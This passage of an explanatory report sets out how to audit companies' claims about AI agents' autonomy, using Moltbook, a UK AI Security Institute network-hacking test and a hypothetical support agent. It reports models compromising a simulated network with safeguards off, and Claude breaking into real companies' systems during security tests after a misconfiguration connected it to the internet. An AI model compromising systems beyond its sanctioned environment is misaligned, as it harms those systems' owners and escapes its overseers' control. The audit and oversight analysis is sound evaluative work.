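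Interruptions are a bigger problem. Moltbook went offline for days after a security breach. Li calls this a 44-hour shutdown, but the start and end times he gives are about 68 hours apart. If an agent posted exactly every four hours, with 20 normal gaps and one of 68 hours, its coefficient of variation would be 1.9, and Li's rule would class it as human-influenced. With a 44-hour gap, the coefficient would still be 1.4. Li removed gaps of less than a second from his data, but he does not mention removing the shutdown.

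This may partly explain why he found far more autonomous accounts when he looked at a few days at a time. In two periods after the restart, the share was 47.9% and then 39.3%, compared with 15.3% for the whole fortnight. (Shorter periods also give an account less time to do something unusual.)

Scripts can also act at irregular intervals. *Form Without Function* (2026) applied the same statistic to the posts and comments of 100 very active Moltbook accounts. Ninety-nine had irregular intervals, but these were typically a few minutes or less, which the study took as a clear sign of automation. A person who schedules prompts at regular intervals can also look like a machine.

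Li did not know the true status of any account, so he used the site's shutdown as a test. When the site returned, every account's login credentials had been reset and owners had to reconnect their agents. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours, 87.7% were irregular, compared with 36.9% overall. Li takes this as confirmation that people were operating the irregular accounts, since people would notice the restart and return first.

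That confirmation is weak. Any account that posted both before the shutdown and soon after it has a long gap in its record, and that gap alone can make the account look irregular. The reset also meant that even a fully automatic agent needed its owner to reconnect it, so the order in which accounts returned may show which owners were paying attention, not who was writing the posts. Elsewhere, Li explains the high share of autonomous accounts after the restart by saying that they needed no reconnection and returned before the people did, which contradicts his main explanation.

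Li's best-known finding is that none of six viral topics, including the religion and the hostility to humans, began with a clearly autonomous account. But Li could classify the first poster for only four of them. If 15.3% of accounts are autonomous and the first posters were a random sample, the chance that none of the four would be autonomous is about 51% (0.847⁴). The finding is therefore compatible with people having started these topics, but it is very weak evidence that they did.

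There is better evidence that people were involved. Security researchers at Wiz, whose work Li cites, found that about 17,000 human accounts were behind the 1.5 million agents Moltbook claimed. The news site 404 Media found that Moltbook's exposed systems let people post as any agent. *When Agents Talk* (2026) explains that owners also write the files that set an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules. An agent can therefore follow its schedule for weeks without a prompt and still say what its owner told it to say.

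Timing was more convincing as evidence of coordination. Four accounts wrote about a third of the comments in Li's initial data, and when two of them commented on the same post, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart. Li concludes that one person's script was running all four. Those comments were both automated and directed by a person, so they don't fit on a scale from "autonomous" to "human".

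### A break-in test and its conditions

A December 1, 2026 result from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, shows why a claim should state the test's conditions. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, compromised the institute's hardest simulated company network without human help in every completed run (AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026)). An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded.

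The headline "GPT-6.2 Astra can break into a company's network by itself" would be fair, but it leaves out most of what the institute tested. The table puts the result into the six-part template for a checkable claim. The conditions come from Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), and the dates come from Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

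| Entry | What the test supports |
|---|---|
| System and version | A pre-release GPT-6.2 Astra, tested from November 10 to 13 with its cyber safeguards off |
| Task | Compromise one simulated network, starting with more internal access than the institute intended but no login details |
| Conditions | Automated defences but no security team responding; no internet access, cloud systems or real users |
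| Permitted human input | A goal at the start, then nothing |
| Rate of input | Zero in 12 runs |
| Who handles failure | Nobody needs to, because the network is a simulation |

The task was easier because a configuration mistake gave the models extra access and the network had no defenders. But experts had reviewed the network's security, and the institute had not planted a weakness for the models to find, as it had in earlier tests. The network was also smaller than most real ones, which gave the models less to search but fewer ways in.

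Twelve successes in 12 runs is impressive, though a model that fails one time in five would still have about a 7% chance of succeeding in all 12. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 runs, and an unrelated technical fault cut short a twelfth, so "every completed run" is the accurate wording. The headline figure of five hours is GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, and its median was 15.4 hours.

On autonomy alone, the result is about as clear as such evidence gets, because the institute controlled the environment and could know that nobody had helped. No outsider can know that about a robotaxi. However, the institute did not test the product that OpenAI sells. The public version has safeguards that limit help with hacking, and the institute states that its results do not describe the model with those safeguards on.

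### From a test to a product

Each method leaves a different part of the human contribution out of sight.

| Method | Examples | What it can establish | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating the task | Devin, Remote Labor Index, the Epoch and AI Security Institute tests | How often an agent finishes alone under stated conditions | Whether a company adds people when it serves customers |
| Inspecting the product | Cursor's browser | Whether the product works and what it is made of | The instructions and the abandoned attempts |
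| Documenting human input | First Proof's second batch, interaction cards | What people contributed to one result | Anything that nobody wrote down |
| Reading public behaviour | Moltbook | Automatic schedules and coordinated accounts | Who decided what the accounts would say |

Repeating the task gives the strongest evidence of capability, especially when the testers run the agent on their own computers. If the company runs it, staff may be ready to make a test order succeed, a problem Nate's investors allegedly faced.

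A capable model can be part of a heavily staffed product. A bank might use an agent that could handle 99% of its customers' requests alone and still have an employee approve each one, because its lawyers insist or because mistakes on the remaining 1% would be expensive. Finding people behind a product therefore does not show that the model needs them. Testers can find out by letting the agent finish a random sample of tasks before anyone corrects it, in a setting where mistakes do no harm, and comparing the results with the product's usual results.

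Test results can still make a claim about a product more or less believable. Suppose a design company says that its agent, built on Fable 5, completes 95% of clients' projects without human involvement. Fable 5 completed about 16% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index to a professional standard. The company might have much easier projects, less demanding clients or a better set-up, or people might be repairing much of the agent's work. An investigator can't tell which from the benchmark, but the gap is a good reason to ask for payroll records and check whether the company is paying people to do that work.

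## How to audit an agent's autonomy claim

The company that runs an AI agent has most of the records that could confirm or refute claims about the agent's autonomy, so the strongest check is an audit by an outsider who can see those records. An audit needs seven steps, and earlier cases show what an investigator can miss by skipping any of them.

| Step | A case that shows the need for it |
|---|---|
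| 1. Restate the claim in the six-part template | Presto's "non-intervention" rate ignored the remote staff who entered the orders |
| 2. List every point where a person can act | Presto's supplier also used people, and Air AI left much of the work to its customers |
| 3. Obtain logs that attribute each action to the model or a person | Tesla reportedly failed to mark a remote operator in two reports of crashes under remote control |
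| 4. Draw a random sample from all tasks, including abandoned ones | Devin spent more than a day on an impossible task, which a log might record as a day without interventions |
| 5. Run the system with the human channels closed | Nate's founder allegedly kept engineers ready to complete investors' test orders |
| 6. Compare the logs with payroll, contractor and access records | Waymo's staffing figures put a ceiling on how much attention its cars could get |
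| 7. Publish the rate, its uncertainty and the type of help | Cruise's percentage did not separate requests for confirmation from rescues |

### A support agent and its 95%

A hypothetical firm sells a customer-support agent to online shops and advertises that the agent resolves 95% of support tickets alone. In one ticket, a customer writes that her lamp arrived broken, and the agent looks up the order, apologizes and sends a new lamp.

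The advertisement leaves open which tickets count, what "resolves" means and whose help would contradict the claim. The auditor should write down what an ordinary buyer would take it to mean: of all the tickets customers open in a quarter, 95% end with the problem solved without action by any person at the firm, its contractors or the shop. The auditor and the firm should agree on this wording before anyone looks at the data, so that the firm can't choose a wording to fit the result.

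Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that it is premature to talk of auditing AI companies because they don't make structured, standardized claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify. This is a fair criticism of claims about catastrophic risk. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) divides its argument about misaligned models (ones that pursue goals their developers did not intend) into eight numbered claims, but most of them depend on words such as "unlikely" and "low", which an auditor can't count. A claim about support tickets is much easier to audit because it has a numerator and a denominator.

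Next the auditor lists the people who take part in the work. An employee of the support firm or the shop might sort tickets before they reach the agent, approve a refund, rewrite a draft, answer the agent's questions or phone the customer. NHTSA's questions to Tesla are a good model, especially the one about which operating conditions only staff monitor. The support firm should likewise have to say whether the agent recognizes when a customer is threatening to sue, or whether an employee has to notice.

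The logs need to record the time of each action, the software version, the account used, and whether the action came before the customer got her answer. People and the agent also need separate accounts. Moltbook's exposed systems let people post as any agent, so the account name on a post did not prove who wrote it.

A company that searches its own logs in good faith can still miss some of them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which Claude had broken into real companies' systems during security tests. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, it found a set that the scan had missed, which contained a fourth incident. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first pass flagged,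 and found nothing else as severe.

The support auditor should therefore start with a count from outside the agent's log, such as the number of messages that reached the shops' inboxes, and check that the log contains the same number of tickets.

The auditor then draws 400 tickets at random from everything customers sent that quarter, including conversations they abandoned. Of these, 50 went to staff before the agent replied, and the agent resolved 332 with no human action. The firm leaves out the 50, so its rate is 332/350, or 95%. On all tickets the rate is 332/400, or 83%. The usual formula gives a 95% margin of error of

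1.96 × √(0.83 × 0.17 ÷ 400) ≈ 3.7 percentage points,

so the true rate is probably between about 79% and 87%. An unlucky sample is not a plausible explanation for the gap between that range and 95%.

The firm could accurately say, "Our agent resolves 95% of the tickets it answers." But the firm decides which tickets the agent answers, so it can raise the rate by giving the agent fewer tickets. If it had sent the 18 unresolved tickets to staff at the start, its rate would have been 332/332, or 100%, but the agent would still have resolved 332 tickets.

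The results should list missing records separately. When METR reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, it found that the company had counted one missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". One answer can affect the result of a small survey, and the records missing from a ticket log may be the ones where something unusual happened.

### Closing the human channels

The sample shows what happened while people were available to help. To find out what the agent can do alone, the auditor reruns the same tickets in a copy of the shop's system, with nobody watching the approval queue and every contractor locked out.

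People can easily believe that a channel is closed when it is open. In the security tests that led to Anthropic's four incidents, Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. The support auditor can test the human channels by having the agent send a few requests for help and checking that nobody answers.

Suppose people acted on 63 of the 400 tickets. Those are the most informative to repeat. If the agent resolves 50 of them correctly, staff were mostly providing reassurance. If it resolves five, they were doing work the agent can't do. The auditor should also repeat some of the 332 tickets that the agent supposedly resolved alone. If it fails on a quarter of those, either the copy differs from the live system or people had been helping in ways the log didn't record.

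Feng and colleagues propose a more gradual version, which they call an assisted evaluation. The agent first tries the tasks alone. If its success rate falls below a chosen threshold, a person (or another AI playing the user) approves or rejects its actions. Later rounds add more help, such as advice, until the agent reaches the threshold. The final level of help is the least the agent needs.

Suppose the support agent resolves 84% of tickets alone, 86% when a person approves or rejects its actions, and 93% when the person also answers its questions. At a 90% threshold, the agent needs a consultant, which makes it Level 3 on the scale of Feng and colleagues, but at an 80% threshold it would be Level 5. A level from this kind of test therefore means little unless the tester states the threshold. The test can take five rounds if it starts with no help, so Feng and colleagues suggest starting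 at the level the tester expects.

An auditor can use payroll to check whether the log left people out. If the firm's agent receives 40,000 tickets a month, people act on about 6,300 of them, judging by the sample. At eight minutes each, that is 840 hours of work. If payroll and contractor invoices show 4,000 hours of support work, the estimate leaves 3,160 hours unaccounted for, enough to handle another 23,700 tickets at the same rate.

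If the hours don't match, there may be an innocent explanation, such as telephone calls or labelling old tickets to train the next version. Access records can help settle this because they show which accounts opened which tickets and when. If a contractor opened a ticket 30 seconds before the agent replied, the auditor should ask him what he did. Matching hours would be good evidence that the log is complete, but they wouldn't account for help from the shops' employees, who are not on the firm's payroll.

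### Separating approvals from rescues

A single rate of human involvement would treat a manager who approves a $2,000 refund the same as a contractor who rewrites a wrong answer. The firm should publish them separately. In the invented sample, the 400 tickets might divide like this:

| What happened | Tickets | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The agent resolved the ticket with no human action | 332 | 83% |
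| A safety rule sent the ticket to staff at the start, for example because of suspected fraud | 30 | 7.5% |
| Staff took the ticket at the start because the agent could not handle that kind of problem | 20 | 5% |
| A person approved the agent's action, as the firm's rules require | 7 | 1.75% |
| A person corrected the agent or finished its work | 6 | 1.5% |
| The customer gave up without an answer | 5 | 1.25% |

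People handled 37 tickets because of safety rules and 26 because of the agent's limitations. If the firm published only the total, it could improve its headline figure by dropping the safety rules. California's disengagement counts created a similar incentive. If the firm lists the two counts separately, a buyer can see that it chose to send those 37 tickets to people, and might well prefer a firm with such rules.

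The firm could still describe a rescue as an approval. The auditor can check how often approvers reject or change what the agent proposes. An approver who does so once in 100 times is acting as a safeguard, but one who does so 40 times in 100 is regularly correcting the agent. The auditor can also check how long approvals take. An average of two seconds would suggest that users are approving actions without thinking, a problem that Feng and colleagues ask how designers can prevent.

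If the firm counted the five abandoned tickets as successes, assuming that silent customers were satisfied, it would have 337 successes out of 350 and advertise a 96% success rate.

The published result should also state the dates, software versions, definitions and number of missing records, much as Google DeepMind's proposed interaction cards would for a mathematical result. It should give separate verdicts on whether the claim is true and whether the company's own evidence supports it. For example, in its review of Anthropic's February report, METR agreed that the risk from automated research was very low because of evidence from outside the report, but judged the report's own evidence inadequate.

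### Where the comparison with cars fails

Much of the procedure comes from auditing robotaxis, but a support ticket, like a coding task, has no clear endpoint. A customer may ask for a refund, accept a voucher and complain again a week later. Before sampling, an auditor needs a rule for such cases, for instance that a ticket counts as resolved only if the customer doesn't raise the same problem again within 14 days.

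Agents also change quickly. If the firm updates its agent weekly, a quarter's sample of 400 tickets covers 13 versions, and the 83% is an average across them, even though the firm no longer runs most of them. Each version has only about 31 tickets in the sample, which gives a margin of error of about 13 percentage points, so the audit can't show whether last week's update made the agent better or worse.

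A robotaxi company owns its cars and employs or hires the people who help the cars, but the support firm's agent runs inside other companies' systems, where some of the human work happens. If a shop assistant fixes the agent's mistakes each evening, that work would not appear in the firm's log or payroll. To find it, the auditor would need permission from a sample of shops to see their records, and the shops that agree may not be typical.

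The biggest difference is that an agent often should ask for help. Passengers would like a robotaxi never to need a remote assistant, but a shop may want its agent to ask before giving away $2,000, however good the agent's judgement is. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) therefore separates permission to take part in an action from permission to take it without asking. Its scale runs from A0, where the agent only observes, to A4, where it can delegate authority to other agents. At A2 the agent needs human approval before doing anything consequential, and at A3 it can act alone within set limits.

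An agent can have different levels for different actions. The support firm could say that its agent has A3 authority for refunds up to $50 and A2 authority above that. A buyer would learn much more from this than from "95% alone", and an auditor could check it by looking for refunds over $50 that nobody approved.

### What reviewers could see at Anthropic

The support firm might claim trade secrecy, as robotaxi companies do. It can reasonably withhold its agent's instructions and client list, but not the resolution rate it advertised. It can give an auditor confidential access to the withheld material and let her publish her conclusions. Anthropic has tried this with METR several times, on different terms.

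METR's October 2026 review had the narrowest access. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied entirely on the internal version of Anthropic's August report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they called relatively lightweight. They assessed whether misaligned models might cause a catastrophe, not how much work the models do alone, but an autonomy auditor who received only one document would face the same limits.

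The reviewers could check the reasoning. They agreed the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They could also compare the internal report with the public one. Examples Anthropic left out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would have concluded.

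The reviewers could not draw their own sample of transcripts or test the monitoring themselves, and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Anthropic also had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, though it made no redactions. In the support example, an auditor with this kind of access might learn from an internal memo that the 95% leaves out 50 of every 400 tickets, but she could not discover that contractors were working outside the log.

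METR had much deeper access for its assessment of research speed, published in November. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR saw internal measurements and interviewed researchers between August 12 and October 29. METR found that the public report had been more definite than the private one. Anthropic told the public that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. The private report put the central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be above two. From one of the private figures, METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97. "Less than two" is accurate, but most readers would take it to mean something lower than 1.97, and only someone with the private report could have pointed this out.

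METR did not ask to use the unreleased models and was not given the chance to, so this was still an audit of records and interviews. Anthropic could turn down individual requests, and METR says the company had the right to redact any non-public information. METR could disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it. This right to disclose redactions is worth copying in any confidential audit because it lets readers tell how much they are taking on trust.

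Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced broader terms on October 15, too late for the October review. The Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) describes the terms. Six METR researchers get company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto what they publish and can require redactions only in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data and legally privileged material. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Auditors with this kind of access could carry out most of the seven steps, provided the access includes payroll and contractor records.

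Critics doubt that METR is independent enough to use this access well. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. Some METR staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies, METR works in a building that also hosts lab staff, and Anthropic can withdraw the access at any time. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to step aside. Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess.

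A friendly auditor and the firm's power to withdraw access are serious problems when an audit judges catastrophic risk, because readers can't easily check the judgement. Both matter less when the auditor is counting something. If a second auditor can recount the same 400 tickets, a friendly first auditor can do little to help the firm. The power to withdraw access is harder to solve, because a firm could end an audit as soon as the auditor asked for the contractors' invoices. A contract that lets the auditor announce that the audit ended early, and say what she had asked for, would at least embarrass a firm that did this.

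### Privacy, cost and gaming

Support tickets contain names, addresses and sometimes medical or financial details, but an auditor can do most of her work without seeing them. To establish who acted on a ticket, she needs only the list of actions, with a code in place of each person's name. Each person's code must be the same in the log, the payroll and the access records so that she can match them. She needs to read the messages only to judge whether the agent solved the problem, and she can do that on the firm's own computers without taking copies away.

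The time an audit takes depends mostly on how precise the answer has to be. If checking a ticket takes 15 minutes, 400 tickets take 100 hours. Reducing the margin of error from 3.7 points to 2 would require about 1,360 tickets and 340 hours. The extra precision isn't needed here, since the first 400 tickets already rule out 95%. Building a copy of a shop's system for the closed-channel test would probably take more work than the sampling. A small firm could start by restating its claim, listing the people and comparing the log with payroll. These steps take fairly little work and would have exposed a case like Nate's.

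A firm that knows when an audit will take place might lock contractors out for that week, or send difficult tickets to staff before the agent sees them. The auditor should therefore choose past dates at random, and ask the firm to preserve its records before she announces which dates she wants. She should also define what counts as one ticket. If the firm split each of its 332 successes into two tickets, one for the question and one for the follow-up, its success rate would rise from 83% to 91% (664/732).

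### Which rules reach an autonomy claim

Feng and colleagues propose "autonomy certificates", which an outside body would issue to an agent's developer. The developer would submit a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", a structured argument with evidence that the agent operates at a particular level and no higher. The body would then run its own private tests. A change to the agent's model, tools or surroundings could invalidate the certificate, though minor updates would qualify for a faster renewal. Even so, a firm that updates its agent weekly could need 52 renewals a year.

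A certificate would set a maximum level of autonomy, because its main purpose is to limit risk, while an advertisement claims a minimum. Certifying the support agent at Level 4 or below would not confirm the 95% figure, because an agent that needs constant help could hold the same certificate. A certificate could still contradict an advertisement. If a firm had certified its agent as Level 3 but told customers that it worked entirely alone, an investigator could compare the two, as the California DMV compared Tesla's advertising with Tesla's own description of the product. A certificate could also miss work done by the developer's contractors, because the levels don't cover them.

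US consumer law covers autonomy claims, as the FTC's case against Air AI shows. In the support example, the firm would argue that 95% is true of the tickets its agent answers, but most buyers would probably take "support tickets" to mean all of them. Securities law also covers these claims when a company makes them to investors, as Presto did, even if the system came from a supplier. A company that repeats its supplier's 95% to investors would be wise to ask for the evidence. But neither case arose from a routine check. Regulators acted after the claims were public, and nobody had to audit them beforehand.

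State laws on frontier AI (the most advanced general models) require some checks in advance, but not of autonomy claims. An Illinois law passed in 2026 will require large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year, starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later. In *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine notes that similar laws in California and New York don't require audits, and that Illinois also sets rules on auditors' competence, conflicts of interest and publication. In *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), the law firm Cooley sees a shift from companies documenting how they manage risk to demonstrating that their processes work.

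The audits test whether a company complies with the law's requirements for a safety framework, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. LegiScan's summary in *IL SB0315* (2026) says the framework covers how the company assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, its cybersecurity, its internal governance and the risks of using frontier models inside the company. A misleading resolution rate for support tickets is not a catastrophic risk. The firm that sells the support agent probably wouldn't count as a frontier developer either, since it may rent its model from one. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, so the seller's customers could not sue under it.

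The Illinois audits could still indirectly test one kind of autonomy claim, that a person approves certain actions by the agents a developer uses internally. Developers must describe how they make sure they follow their frameworks, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). If a developer's framework included such a claim, an auditor would have good reason to ask for the approval records.
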